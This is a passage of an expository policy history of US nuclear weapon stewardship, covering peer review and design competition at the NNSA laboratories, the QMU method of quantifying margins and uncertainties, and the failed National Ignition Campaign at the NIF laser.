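In 2013 the House Armed Services Committee asked for an independent assessment of peer review and design competition at the laboratories, and the NNSA commissioned it from the National Academies. The study had to cover the quality of peer review, the incentives for it, the cost and effectiveness of alternatives, known successes and failures, and how reviews should change as the laboratories took on wider national security work. Its fourteen committee members visited all three laboratories. Paul Peercy, an engineering dean who co-chaired the study with the physicist Jill Dahlburg, later testified that the NNSA had gone "out of its way" to provide full information (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA*, 2016).

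The National Academies committee concluded that peer review at all three laboratories was generally "healthy and robust". It thought the incentives for review were clear, because managers valued it and scientists wanted to avoid embarrassing mistakes.

Outside the annual assessment and life extension programmes, neither Los Alamos nor Livermore had written guidance on when work needs a review, how to conduct it, who should take part or what to do with the findings. The last omission matters most, because a laboratory can hold an excellent review and then ignore the findings. The committee asked for short guidance, and Dahlburg told the House that she did not want "another process that becomes a time sink".

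Sandia, by contrast, had detailed written guidance, which it finished in September 2014, the month the committee met its staff. The guidance called for broad use of outside experts, but the committee found that reviews of components and subsystems involved them only occasionally. Sandia has no full counterpart in the United States, so it has to look for these experts in industry, universities, the other laboratories and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

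Sandia's staff once made a mathematical error in analyzing a safety signal in a system that arms and fires a weapon. In-house reviews missed it, but a reviewer from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it. The Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

The committee also heard of reviews that raised valid concerns that were not fully resolved. The results of one review, of an igniter for the B61 bomb's spin rocket motor, were not solid enough to convince the production team to pay for a complete fix. In other cases, the Navy or Air Force declined to adopt the recommended remedies, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

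The committee acknowledged that it had few examples of peer review leading to a major change of course. It said this was because the laboratories' teams are good and usually get things right, and because designers often find their own mistakes while preparing for a review. Both reasons are plausible, but major changes would also be rare if reviewers shared the designers' assumptions, and a list of successes is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

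The National Academies committee looked for cases in which peer review had missed a problem and reported no clear examples. This is limited evidence that peer review works, because without nuclear tests, a mistake in the nuclear part of a warhead that every reviewer missed could stay hidden indefinitely, and a committee searching the record would not find it. At Sandia, several people whose job was to catch a mathematical error missed it, and it came to light only because somebody from elsewhere took part. The committee also warned that insiders can be too close to a technology to see its weaknesses.

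### Should the laboratories compete again?

The committee was much more worried about the decline of design competition. Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal warhead design competitions during the Cold War, but they had held no full one since 1992. The last people with experience of designing and testing a nuclear weapon would be gone within about a decade. The committee proposed a series of competitions in which teams would design, engineer, build and test a prototype without a nuclear explosion, with a clear understanding that it would never enter the stockpile. The co-chairs later imagined starting a competition perhaps every five years, with a few dozen laboratory staff and at modest cost.

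The reason Peercy gave the House for this was that scientists cannot do experiments in every condition that matters, so they rely on models, and "the two different labs' models give different answers". Dahlburg added that physicists who don't compare their work with experiments can easily delude themselves.

A prototype would show whether the factories could build a design, and a hydrodynamic test could show which laboratory had better predicted the implosion. Neither would show whose model of the nuclear phases was right. Competition is therefore easier to justify as training for designers than as a way to settle disagreements between codes.

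Two physicists who could not attend the hearing objected in writing. In *Comments on Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security* (2016), Roy Schwitters, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, strongly endorsed keeping independent design teams at the two laboratories and agreed that weapon scientists need challenging work. But he found the proposal for prototypes "so vague and poorly supported" that nobody could analyse it seriously. He wrote that the committee had not explained how to run a competition or choose a winner, why only design skills needed exercise, or what the government should do with the resulting designs, which might cause concern about the spread of weapons.

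Schwitters also compared the committee's conclusions with the task Congress had set. He found that the committee had not evaluated the effectiveness, efficiency and cost of other ways to conduct reviews or competitions, or addressed how peer review should adapt to the laboratories' wider mission. So although the committee judged that the existing system worked well, its conclusions don't show whether another would do better for the same money.

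Richard Garwin, who had earlier objected to part of the stewardship plan, shared some of these doubts. Ambrose (2016), in *Physicists Present Divergent Views on Need for Nuclear Weapon Design Competitions*, reports that Garwin thought competitions could refresh designers' skills, but that the proposal had too little detail for anyone to weigh its benefits against its costs. He argued that the United States would rarely need a nuclear weapon with new capabilities to counter another country's improvements, and that designers could also practise on the laboratories' nonproliferation and counter-terrorism work. Both men warned that competitions might be destabilising. So did Jim Cooper, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, who complained that the committee had ignored how other countries might react.

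Cooper also asked whether everyone had agreed with the report. The committee's fourteen members had, but Peercy conceded that some of the outside experts who reviewed it before publication "did not fully support the conclusions". Dahlburg said that the committee had accommodated all their comments in the end. Cooper asked to see the comments and learned that the Academies keep them confidential. Congress had asked for the study so that it would not have to take the laboratories' word, but members of Congress could not read the reviewers' objections even though the report was public.

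### Errors that both laboratories share

Peercy worried about models that disagree. For the annual assessment, it is more dangerous if Los Alamos and Livermore agree and are both wrong, because disagreement at least alerts people to a problem.

Their separate codes and physics models give them some independence. In 2015, for example, they took fundamentally different approaches to plutonium's equation of state, which relates its pressure, density and temperature. When scientists examined how well each approach fitted the data, they resolved some long-standing differences and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations. A single laboratory with one model might never have noticed a problem.

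Their data are much less independent. Both laboratories tune their codes to the same archive of nuclear tests, which the 2009 committee found to contain errors. The law gives independent teams access to the whole archive, and they need it to do serious work. But if a test record is wrong, a team that uses it may repeat the original designers' mistake. Designers at the two laboratories also learn from the same history of successful weapons. The NNSA funds both laboratories and has encouraged the code sharing that worries some observers. Both laboratories also benefit if the government believes that stewardship works.

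Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose each laboratory overlooks a certain kind of flaw 10 times in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook it only once in 100 times. Now suppose that 4 of each laboratory's 10 misses happen together, because both laboratories rely on the same faulty record, and that their other mistakes remain unrelated. Both then overlook the flaw about 4.4 times in 100. Adding a third laboratory that uses the same record would reduce this only to about 4.0. A better measurement, or a reviewer who doubted the record, would help far more.

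Defenders of the system can reply that rivals have every reason to find each other's errors, and there is evidence for this. Peercy told the House Armed Services Committee that reviews between the laboratories became much more common after Livermore's first three tests failed. In a later design study for a proposed replacement warhead, each team criticised the other's work at a large meeting, and both designs improved substantially. But the teams had to criticise each other in front of government officials, early in the process, and both laboratories still felt resentment about it when the National Academies committee reported.

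The annual assessment is designed to avoid that kind of contest. It has no winner or loser and no money at stake, so a Livermore scientist gains little beyond professional satisfaction from finding a flaw in the W76. Los Alamos also assesses Livermore's warheads, so each laboratory knows it will be treated as it treats the other. The public record does not show whether this encourages candour or tact.

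Livermore is well placed to notice a programming error or a doubtful choice of model at Los Alamos, because its own calculation will probably come out differently. But however fierce the rivalry, it may well miss an assumption that its own scientists have always made too. The cases the laboratories described to the 2015 committee fit this pattern. The two laboratories settled the equation of state between themselves, but when they disagreed about how far ageing plutonium was a concern, someone with experience of nuclear fuel, and none of weapons, suggested a method that both adopted. Agreement between Los Alamos and Livermore is therefore good evidence against a slip by one of them, but much weaker evidence against an error in their common data or training.

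After the hearing, Cooper asked in writing whether peer review would suffer if the same people sat on the boards of both laboratories. Peercy and Dahlburg answered that the laboratories would keep their independence as long as each director was "attentive and vigilant". They offered no other safeguard, although the reviews are supposed to test the directors' own judgments. The NNSA could help outsiders judge the laboratories' independence by publishing how many staff move between them and how much of their code they share, which would probably reveal nothing about weapon design.

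Cooper also asked whether any member of the committee had a continuing contract with Los Alamos or Livermore. The co-chairs described how the Academies screen members for conflicts of interest and balance their biases, but did not say whether any member had one.

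## Margins and uncertainties: the numbers behind a certification

Before a laboratory director can tell the government that a warhead needs no nuclear test, the laboratory has to judge how close the weapon is to failing and how uncertain that estimate is. For decades designers relied mostly on experience. In 2001 the laboratories began to put numbers on both, using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU.

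The method arose from a management problem as much as a scientific one. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a review by the JASON group, recall that many outsiders in the 1990s saw the laboratories' research as "a giant sandbox" with no clear connection to the state of the warheads. To remedy this, Bruce Goodwin, who ran the weapons work at Livermore, and Ray Juzaitis, his counterpart at Los Alamos, proposed a "watch list" of the features most critical to a weapon's performance in a 2003 white paper. For each feature, the laboratories would calculate how close it was to failing and how uncertain that calculation was.

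### Gates and margins

A nuclear explosion is a chain of events, each of which has to go well enough to set off the next. Weapon scientists call each requirement a gate. Eardley and colleagues explain the idea with a petrol engine, in which the spark needs a certain minimum energy to ignite the fuel. If the spark is weaker than that, the fuel doesn't burn, but making it stronger adds almost nothing to the energy released, so an engineer wants to know how far the normal spark is above the minimum.

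That distance is the margin, M. The uncertainty, U, covers how far wrong the estimate and the threshold might be. The laboratories divide one by the other:

M = best estimate − minimum required

confidence ratio = M / U

When the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 1, the possible error is as large as the margin, so the laboratories want a ratio comfortably above 1. Goodwin and Juzaitis's white paper required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly" for every critical issue. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, points out that the white paper did not define "significantly".

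In a made-up example, the sprinklers on the top floor of a tall office building must deliver at least 100 litres of water a minute in a fire. The engineers can't run the system at full flow without flooding the offices, so they calculate the flow instead. Their best estimate is 130 litres a minute, which leaves a margin of 30 litres a minute.

They can think of two ways to be wrong. The pump may deliver 12 litres less than its makers measured, and friction in the pipes may cost 16 litres more than the engineers calculated. One engineer adds these figures, because both could happen at once. U is then 28, and M/U is 30/28, or about 1.07. Her colleague objects that the pump and the pipes have nothing to do with each other, so both errors are unlikely to reach their full size in the same building. He combines them as a root sum of squares:

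U = √(12² + 16²) = √400 = 20

M/U is now 30/20, or 1.5, although nothing in the building has changed. He is right if the two errors are independent. But if the same faulty flow meter supplied both figures, the errors would be correlated, and her answer would be closer.

Suppose also that a builder added a bend to the pipe that appears on no drawing and reduces the flow by 15 litres. A correct best estimate would be 115 litres, which leaves a margin of 15. Even with the smaller U, the ratio would be 15/20, or 0.75. The engineers don't know about the bend, so they still report 1.5.

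A weapon must pass many gates, and a good ratio at each one does not make the weapon as a whole equally reliable. If ten gates each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the weapon would fail almost 10 per cent of the time. The gates may not be independent, because a weapon that barely passes one may reach the next in worse condition. A science council that advised the NNSA reported in 2004 that it had seen no evidence of any method, "even in principle", for combining the separate margins and uncertainties into an overall probability that the weapon would work. Officials at both design laboratories told GAO that they do not attempt this. They check that the margin exceeds the uncertainty at each critical point, and experts then judge the weapon as a whole.

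### Where the uncertainty comes from

The margin is usually easier to estimate than the uncertainty, U. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a committee's 2009 evaluation for Congress, gives the most detailed public account of how the laboratories arrived at U.

Some of the uncertainty comes from measurement, because nobody knows the properties of a weapon's materials exactly. Scientists therefore run the code many times with different plausible values and see how much the result varies. The committee found that the laboratories had concentrated on this kind of study and needed to do more. They had varied only a small set of inputs, and varying more would almost certainly have widened the spread of results. They also tended to assume that an imperfect code can still correctly calculate how its results change with the inputs.

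Numerical error comes from dividing the simulated weapon into cells of finite size. Programmers can measure this error on simple problems, but the National Research Council committee found that the laboratories did not estimate it for weapon calculations. The best computers of the time could not run the most detailed physics models with cells so small that shrinking them further would barely change the answer.

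Model error is the difference between the equations and nature. To estimate it, the laboratories set the codes' adjustable "knobs" to fit some of the data, then compared simulations with old tests. The committee counted four knobs and considered them, together, the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. Numerical and programming errors can also cause mismatches with the tests. Unless scientists estimate those errors separately, they may blame the physics for a mismatch that the simulation's cell size caused.

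Expert judgment affects all of these estimates, since someone has to choose the range for each input and decide which old tests are relevant. Judgment also helps to locate the cliff. The National Research Council's *Overview* of the same evaluation notes that designers rarely tested weapons near the threshold of failure, so the minimum in the formula also depends heavily on simulation. The committee concluded that the laboratories could not reduce QMU to "a black box of mathematical formulas".

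Uncertainty about the physics also has different consequences from variation between devices. The National Research Council committee illustrated this with two invented cases. In the first, loose manufacturing makes 10 per cent of devices faulty, so using two gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one works. In the second, all the devices are practically identical, but scientists are only 90 per cent sure of the value of a material property, and if they are wrong, every device fails. The chance that at least one works is then 90 per cent, however many devices there are. A large stockpile therefore protects a country against scattered defects but not against a shared mistake in the physics, and a single value of U may not show which kind of uncertainty it mostly reflects.

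### Errors that nobody has listed

U includes only the errors that someone has identified and estimated. If the sprinkler engineers improved their flow meter and halved their uncertainty about friction, U would shrink and the ratio would rise, but they would be no closer to discovering the extra bend. An analyst who works on the known errors can therefore become more confident while the largest error goes unnoticed.

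One response is to allow for unknown errors. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a primer for newcomers at Livermore, lists "Unknown-Unknowns" among the sources of uncertainty and says that analysts add a contribution for them. This is better than assuming that the list is complete. But nobody can calculate the right allowance for an error without knowing what the error is, so the size of the allowance is another expert judgment.

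Eardley and colleagues were impatient with the objection, writing that people invoke unknown unknowns to block anything short of a return to testing, and that designers by then understood nearly everything about weapon design at least qualitatively. The objection is a poor reason to reject this method in particular, because it applies to every method, and a few new tests would leave unknown errors too. But qualitative understanding does not give a number for U. Four years later the National Research Council committee reported that the codes still left out some phenomena that scientists already recognised as potentially important. The JASON panel itself conceded that the method could not rule out a failure mode that everyone had missed.

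The panel also proposed estimating roughly how often experts are wrong by counting the nuclear tests that had surprised their planners, either because the yield was not what they expected or because a device produced a nuclear yield when it should have produced none. After informal conversations with laboratory staff, it guessed that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests had done so, or 2 per cent. (The official count of American tests is 1,054, which would make the share slightly higher.) The panel recommended that a historian who was neither a weapon designer nor an NNSA employee make a proper count, and that the government publish the result.

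Eardley and colleagues compared this with the Space Shuttle. NASA had put the chance of a fatal crash at one in a hundred thousand, but the actual rate was between one and two in a hundred, because experts had ignored known risks. The panel thought that 2 per cent probably overstated the risk for stockpile weapons, since designers had tested and analysed these more carefully than earlier ones. That is reasonable for weapons that remain close to their tested form, but less so for refurbished ones, because designers who find a mistake can no longer correct it and test again. Even so, a published count would have given outsiders a figure based on actual explosions that required no access to the codes.

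### Three outside reviews

The NNSA asked JASON in 2004 whether QMU was consistent and well defined, whether the laboratories gave enough attention to uncertainty, and whether they had a way to ensure that they had found all the important failure modes. The panel included Sidney Drell, one of the physicists at O'Leary's 1993 meeting, as well as Richard Garwin and Roy Schwitters. Los Alamos and Livermore briefed the panel extensively on several weapons, but Sandia gave no briefings. The panel wrote an unclassified main report and a short classified appendix. At first, only the Defense Department, the NNSA and its laboratories could receive even the main report.

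M/U was between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes that Eardley and colleagues heard about. At least one component had an unsatisfactory ratio, and the laboratory was changing the design to raise it, with a small loss of margin elsewhere. The panel called the method "highly promising" but unfinished. Managers, designers and officials understood QMU differently. Some saw statistics as its foundation, though the panel thought there were too few relevant nuclear tests for that. Some senior designers feared that younger colleagues would trust simulations and neglect the test data, while some of the younger ones expected to spend their time searching for exact answers to badly framed questions. The panel wanted a formal process for identifying every failure mode and an authoritative new paper defining the method.

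A House subcommittee asked GAO to evaluate both the method and the NNSA's management of it. Between August 2004 and December 2005, GAO staff read planning documents and interviewed outside experts and officials at the three laboratories. They asked each laboratory how it used the method and got different answers. They did not try to recalculate any margins.

Livermore staff showed GAO a single confidence ratio for an important failure mode of the W80, a cruise missile warhead. They admitted that their way of combining the uncertainties had limited scientific support, and said they were working on better methods. Los Alamos, which was applying QMU to the W76, preferred not to calculate a single ratio for a gate because its officials worried that the Defense Department might think the method more formal than it was. Livermore and Los Alamos officials also said that Sandia did not really "do"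 QMU, because it could test its components often enough to use ordinary statistics. Sandia's officials replied that they had long used their own version. They said they could not afford enough tests to rely on statistics alone, and could not test parts in the conditions of a nuclear explosion. They also complained that the other two laboratories had left them out of developing the method.

The NNSA had said that QMU was 10 per cent complete at the end of fiscal 2004, but its officials could not show GAO how they had measured this. GAO recommended that the three laboratories agree on a technical approach. The NNSA accepted the need for one, but argued that it had already used QMU effectively and that differences between the design laboratories were healthy, because scientists can be more confident of an answer they reach in more than one way. That is true if both laboratories calculate the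 same thing, but nobody can tell whether they agree when one produces a ratio and the other declines to.

Congress ordered the third review in the defence act for fiscal 2007, partly to learn whether QMU could support certification of a proposed new warhead without testing. The National Research Council committee visited all three laboratories in August and September 2007. It held round-table discussions with designers, received classified material and studied that year's annual assessment in depth. The committee wrote its letter report on the condition of the test archive in a second phase of the same study.

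In the *Summary* of its evaluation, the National Research Council committee called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and urged the laboratories to use it more. The committee agreed with the NNSA that different ways of estimating uncertainty were useful, but it wanted common definitions and written guidance because without them the laboratories' work was harder to compare and follow.

The committee's detailed findings are less reassuring than its verdict. Its chapter on the yearly reports, the National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, shows that in 2007 the laboratories explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed to be most important. A Sandia representative told the committee that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized", and a senior manager there described uncertainty quantification as still a goal and not yet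 a reality. These remarks are credible because Sandia staff had no obvious reason to understate their progress to a committee that would report to Congress. Most of the numbers did not exist yet six years after the laboratories had begun to develop QMU, even though the NNSA was presenting it as the principal method for certification.

### What does a ratio of 1 mean?

The laboratories also disagreed about how to interpret the numbers they did have. In *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties*, Diegert, Klenke and colleagues (2007) described how Sandia intended to apply the method and pointed out that the same ratio means very different things depending on what U contains.

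If U describes ordinary variation between devices, and that variation follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of devices fall within one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the average. If U is one standard deviation and M/U is 1, 84 per cent of devices perform well enough and roughly one in six fails. If U instead reflects only a lack of knowledge, and its limits enclose every possible error, any ratio above 1 means that all the devices work. Diegert and colleagues reported that weapon scientists express this as a reliability of "ONE", and in practice treat it as a statement about certification rather than reliability.

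The design laboratories had some justification for the second reading, because their main difficulty with the nuclear parts is lack of knowledge and they have too few test results to draw a bell curve. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the limits. In the sprinkler example, a U of 20 would guarantee enough water if it enclosed every error, since the flow could not fall below 110 litres. With the undiscovered bend and the original errors at their worst, the flow could fall to 87 litres.

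Sandia did not adopt the design laboratories' ratio as its standard measure. Diegert and colleagues wrote that Sandia's components ranged from some with plenty of test data to others that nobody could test realistically, and that they needed more experience before choosing one measure for all of them. They also recommended that analysts say "frequency" or "belief" rather than "probability", which can mislead. An official who hears that a device has a 95 per cent probability of working may think that 95 devices in 100 will work, when the analyst means that he is 95 per cent sure they all will.

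The National Research Council committee found that the design laboratories had no universally accepted rule on whether U meant one standard deviation or two. In the sprinkler example, with U at 20 litres and the ratio at 1.5, the chance of too little water is about 7 per cent if U is one standard deviation of a bell curve, and about 0.1 per cent if it is two.

Livermore's practice was clearer by 2013. Raboin says that U is usually one standard deviation and that analysts combine independent errors as a root sum of squares. He treats ratios above 3 as high confidence and ratios below 2 as lower confidence, which calls for more detailed work. These rules are closer to Sandia's reading because they don't treat every ratio above 1 as safe.

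But the ratios do not determine the reliability figure that the Defense Department receives for a whole weapon. For that figure, Raboin writes, the laboratories simply assert that the reliability of the nuclear explosive package is 1.0. Even before testing ended, they had too few tests to measure it at a stated level of confidence. The programme also stopped attaching confidence levels to its reliability reports in the mid-1960s. According to a report that Raboin quotes, one reason was to avoid implying that anyone had measured the uncertainty in experts' judgments. An outsider who saw the 1.0 without this explanation could easily mistake it for a measurement.

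### One number, inside and outside

The National Research Council committee said one purpose of QMU was to communicate confidence clearly to people outside the design community, including the general public, but so far QMU has been much more useful to people within that community.

A designer who could once have said that a part had plenty of margin now has to write down a threshold, an estimate and a list of possible errors. A team at the other laboratory can recalculate each of them with its own code or ask why something is missing from the list. Los Alamos told the National Research Council committee that analyzing the W88, a submarine missile warhead with little margin, this way led to two design changes to add more and allowed the laboratory to close a nine-year investigation. The committee thought the ratio was most useful for tracking a single weapon over time. An analyst who calculates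 it the same way each year can see a decline even if the absolute value is doubtful.

Someone who receives only the ratio can do very little with it. Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006), in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, another Sandia paper, objected that important details of the uncertainty disappear when analysts construct such ratios. They insisted that QMU is not a number or a set of numbers, and that it should be only one of the things that inform a decision. The sprinkler system shows how much can disappear. All of these ratios describe the same pump and pipes, without the extra bend:

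| How the analyst calculates the ratio | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the two uncertainties | 30 / 28 = 1.07 |
| Combine them as a root sum of squares | 30 / 20 = 1.5 |
| Treat that 20 as one standard deviation, and use two for U | 30 / 40 = 0.75 |
| Subtract U from the margin before dividing, as Eardley and colleagues define it | 10 / 20 = 0.5 |

Each of these conventions is defensible, but a reader who doesn't know which one the analyst used cannot tell a robust system from a doubtful one. This makes JASON's range of 2 to 10 hard to interpret. A ratio of 2 under the panel's definition is 3 under the more common one, and the panel did not make clear which definition the laboratories had used for those figures.

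A single ratio can also make a judgment look more scientific than it is, as the Los Alamos officials feared. Eardley and colleagues distinguished reliability, which scientists may be able to quantify, from the confidence that the president and the energy secretary need, which "is not a number like M/U". The president and the secretary have to decide whether to trust the people who drew up the watch list, and the ratio doesn't measure how trustworthy those people are.

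Giving outsiders more access would help only to a limited extent. The National Research Council committee concluded that an outside body could examine the laboratories' approach to the annual assessment but could not carry out its own analysis of their results, because most of the necessary expertise is inside the weapons programme. It recommended instead that the laboratories review each other's work more, although this could still miss errors they share.

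The laboratories could still publish some facts about M and U without giving their values. They could state how they define U and combine its parts, how many gates they have identified for each warhead, and how many of those gates have both M and U calculated. They could also report how many gates they added in the past year, which would give some idea of how complete the earlier list was.

The laboratories could also report how reliable their past uncertainty estimates have been. When a new experiment measures a quantity much more accurately than before, scientists can check whether the old estimate was wrong by more than its stated uncertainty, U. If U is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, this should happen in about a third of cases. If it happened in two-thirds, the laboratories would have been overconfident, and anyone could see that from the tally without learning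 what the experiments measured.

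## The National Ignition Campaign: a prediction that failed

Livermore has made at least one major public forecast that outsiders could check against the result. Its simulations indicated that the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the $3.5 billion laser it finished building in 2009, would ignite a tiny capsule of fusion fuel. Livermore then ran a two-year campaign to achieve ignition, which failed. The codes were not weapons codes, but they came from a weapons laboratory and simulated some of the same physics, so the failure raised the question of whether the codes used to assess the stockpile could be trusted.

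### A capsule in a gold cylinder

In nuclear fusion, light atoms join to form heavier ones and release energy, as in the sun and in a hydrogen bomb. NIF's fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, frozen in a thin layer inside a capsule about 2 millimetres across. The capsule sits in a hohlraum, a hollow gold cylinder about a centimetre long with a hole at each end.

The laser beams enter through these holes and heat the inside wall, which gives off X-rays. As GAO explained in a 2010 report on the project, the X-rays heat the capsule's surface until it blows off with rocket-like force, which drives the rest of the shell and the fuel inward. If the implosion is fast and even enough, the centre becomes hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius and the fuel starts to fuse. Each reaction releases a neutron and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle. The alpha particles can heat the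 surrounding fuel until it fuses too, so that the burn spreads by itself. The campaign counted a shot as ignition if the fusion energy at least equalled the laser energy.

Two Livermore codes guided the designs. George Zimmerman began LASNEX in 1970, using a treatment of laser light from an earlier program by Ray Kidder, according to S&TR's *Ignition Codes* (2025). LASNEX simulates a target in two dimensions, which assumes that the target is perfectly symmetrical about its long axis. HYDRA, which Livermore began in 1994, can also simulate targets in three dimensions.

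Designers using these codes expected the laser to have more than enough energy for ignition. In 1990 Livermore predicted that a laser of 1 to 2 megajoules would achieve ignition, with five to ten times as much energy coming out as went in. (A megajoule is roughly the energy of a one-tonne car travelling at 160 kilometres an hour.) By 1997 designers had two-dimensional calculations in which targets ignited at about 1 megajoule, and they planned for NIF to deliver 1.8.

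### What the reviewers warned about

Outside experts reviewed these plans repeatedly. The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy’s Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990) came from a committee under Steven Koonin, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. The committee saw "a reasonable chance" of ignition with the next big laser if a few crucial experiments went well. Its confidence rested partly on Halite/Centurion, a secret programme of underground tests that had shown the basic concept to be sound.

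The committee thought only three uncertainties remained. Material from the shell might mix into the fuel and cool it, the X-rays might squeeze the capsule unevenly, and the plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) inside the hohlraum might scatter the laser light before it reached the wall. The committee also complained that secrecy about target physics restricted the number and variety of people who could criticise the work.

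Koonin also chaired the committee behind the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997). By then Livermore had spent six years working through a list of twelve experimental milestones on Nova, its previous laser, with mixed results. In a hohlraum like the one planned for NIF, Nova compressed capsules to a tenth of their original radius, but the plan called for a twentieth. Later three-dimensional calculations attributed the shortfall to Nova's small number of beams. Designers had decided to fill the hohlraum with gas to hold back the expanding wall. Experiments with the gas gave lower temperatures and more scattered light than before, so several milestones Livermore had already met no longer counted. The codes of the time could not simulate a whole target in three dimensions from basic physics.

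The committee nevertheless concluded that ignition was likely, though not guaranteed, and that the missed compression milestone was no reason to delay construction. The National Academies also wrote in the review's summary that predicting NIF's results would give future weapon scientists a "certification" like the one earlier designers had gained from underground tests.

The Energy Department asked the Academy for this review after abolishing its own fusion advisory committee at the end of 1995, according to Fusion Program Notes' *ICF Academy Panel Report* (1997). A federal court ruled in March 1997 that the Academy's committee had not complied with the law on advisory committees. The department could not use its report until March 2000, as the National Research Council now states at the front of the review. *Unresolved Issues Related to the National Ignition Facility*, which Cochran and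 Paine wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that any commitment beyond limited design work was premature.

JASON was more cautious than the Academy. Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues (2005) noted in *NIF Ignition*, a study for the NNSA, that the target's expected performance rested on computer simulation. The main design was supposed to ignite at 1 megajoule, but the margin was so thin that small unfavourable changes in a few calculated quantities would prevent ignition. The panel thought success in 2010 was possible but unlikely. It wanted Livermore to quantify margins and uncertainties, as the weapons programme was learning to do, and to set up a standing committee of outside reviewers.

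Livermore took four years to create that committee. GAO found that it would report to Livermore's director rather than to the NNSA, and would mostly review work after it was done.

In October 2010, as the experiments were starting, Koonin came back as an under secretary of energy and spent a day and a half at Livermore. His *Initial Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Koonin, 2010) recommended comparing the experiments with other codes as well as LASNEX and HYDRA. He told the team to keep asking itself "How could we be wrong?" He also wanted Livermore to release the simulations it ran before and after each shot, and to make clear which were which. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a better match came from entering the actual conditions of the shot or from changing the physics to suit the result.

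### The campaign

The laser itself worked very well. By mid-2012 it had delivered 1.86 megajoules, and its peak power soon passed 500 trillion watts, both slightly above the design figures. Between June 2011 and late 2012, Livermore fired it 29 times at capsules with frozen fuel layers, usually with 1.2 to 1.6 megajoules.

The team made progress on compressing the fuel. Its report, *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (Lindl, Moses and colleagues, 2012), shows the fuel's areal density, which is its density multiplied by its thickness, rising from about 35 to 85 per cent of the goal. But the team also tracked an index that combined compression with the number of neutrons from fusion. The index would reach 1 when a target released a megajoule of fusion energy, and in May 2012 it was 0.1.

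That month the NNSA held the sixth in the series of reviews that Koonin had started. Most of the ten outside reviewers came from universities, and the others came from Los Alamos, Sandia, Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and Livermore. The Livermore reviewer submitted no written report. Crandall (2012) reported in his summary, *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, that the reviewers had only praise for the laser, the instruments and the quality of the manufactured targets. But the hohlraum and capsule did not behave as the codes had predicted. According to the codes, the existing designs should have ignited, or at least shown substantial alpha heating.

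The discrepancies began in the hohlraum. To reproduce the capsule's motion, modellers had to correct the X-ray intensity by up to 60 per cent, and the correction varied during the shot. Shortly before the review, better data on how the shell material responds to pressure cut this to about 20 per cent, which Crandall still called a substantial anomaly. The shell also moved too slowly. Designers had expected to reach 370 kilometres a second, but when the team drove the shell faster, the yield collapsed above about 300, apparently because shell material was mixing into the fuel. Neutron measurements suggested that the compressed fuel was also lopsided. All three problems that had worried the 1990 committee had now occurred.

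The reviewers considered the most important problem to be that the codes were now little help in choosing the next experiments. They called ignition by the end of the year "highly unlikely", although several thought it achievable within a few years.

The campaign ended on 30 September 2012. It had achieved neither ignition nor an easier goal, clear evidence that alpha particles were heating the fuel. The NNSA's Christopher Deeney told reporters that he would have been announcing ignition if the fusion codes had been accurate (Physics Today, *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition*, 2012). He also said that the NNSA had based the schedule on the assumption that the codes were a good guide. JASON had warned the agency seven years earlier that this left little room for error.

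### Looking for the missing yield

Livermore's modellers had been trying to reproduce the shots during the campaign. *Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility* (Clark, Hinkel and colleagues, 2012) describes how they did it for seven shots from that year. They left out the hohlraum and simulated only the capsule, adjusting the X-ray drive until the timing, speed and compression of the implosion matched the measurements. Then they added the measured roughness of the shell and the ice, and used HYDRA to calculate the rest.

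The simulations got the size of the hot centre about right but overestimated the yield. On average, the real shots produced only 8 per cent of the neutrons calculated with alpha heating included, and 16 per cent of those calculated without it. One full three-dimensional simulation, of a shot on 5 February 2012, used 100 million cells and 2 million hours of processor time. It came closer to the data but still gave too high a yield.

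Clark and colleagues then varied the inputs. When they made the shell five times as rough as it really was, the simulation matched the measured yield and temperature, but the simulated shell broke apart and its compression fell below the measured value. Adding about a millionth of a gram of shell material to the fuel also gave the right yield, but worsened the match with other measurements. A team that had measured only the yield could have accepted either change as the explanation.

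Progress came from new experiments. They showed that the X-rays squeezed the capsule more unevenly than anyone had assumed, and that in some shots more shell material reached the centre. They also implicated the "tent", a thin plastic membrane that holds the capsule in the middle of the hohlraum. Osolin (2015), in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies*, reports what happened when Livermore added these effects to its simulations of a shot from 21 March 2012, the one with the highest compression so far:

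| Simulation of the March 2012 shot | Calculated yield ÷ measured yield |
|---|---|
| One-dimensional | 125 |
| Best two-dimensional simulation published earlier | 15 |
| Three-dimensional, with the new effects | 1.5 |

The last figure is impressive, but the modellers knew the measured yield before they started. They also applied the full model to only one shot, whereas earlier simulations had overestimated yields by factors of 3 to 10 across the whole campaign. However, they had separate evidence for each effect, so the improvement deserves more trust than a match obtained by making the shell artificially rough. The result explains a past failure but doesn't show whether the model would have predicted the yield of a different shot.

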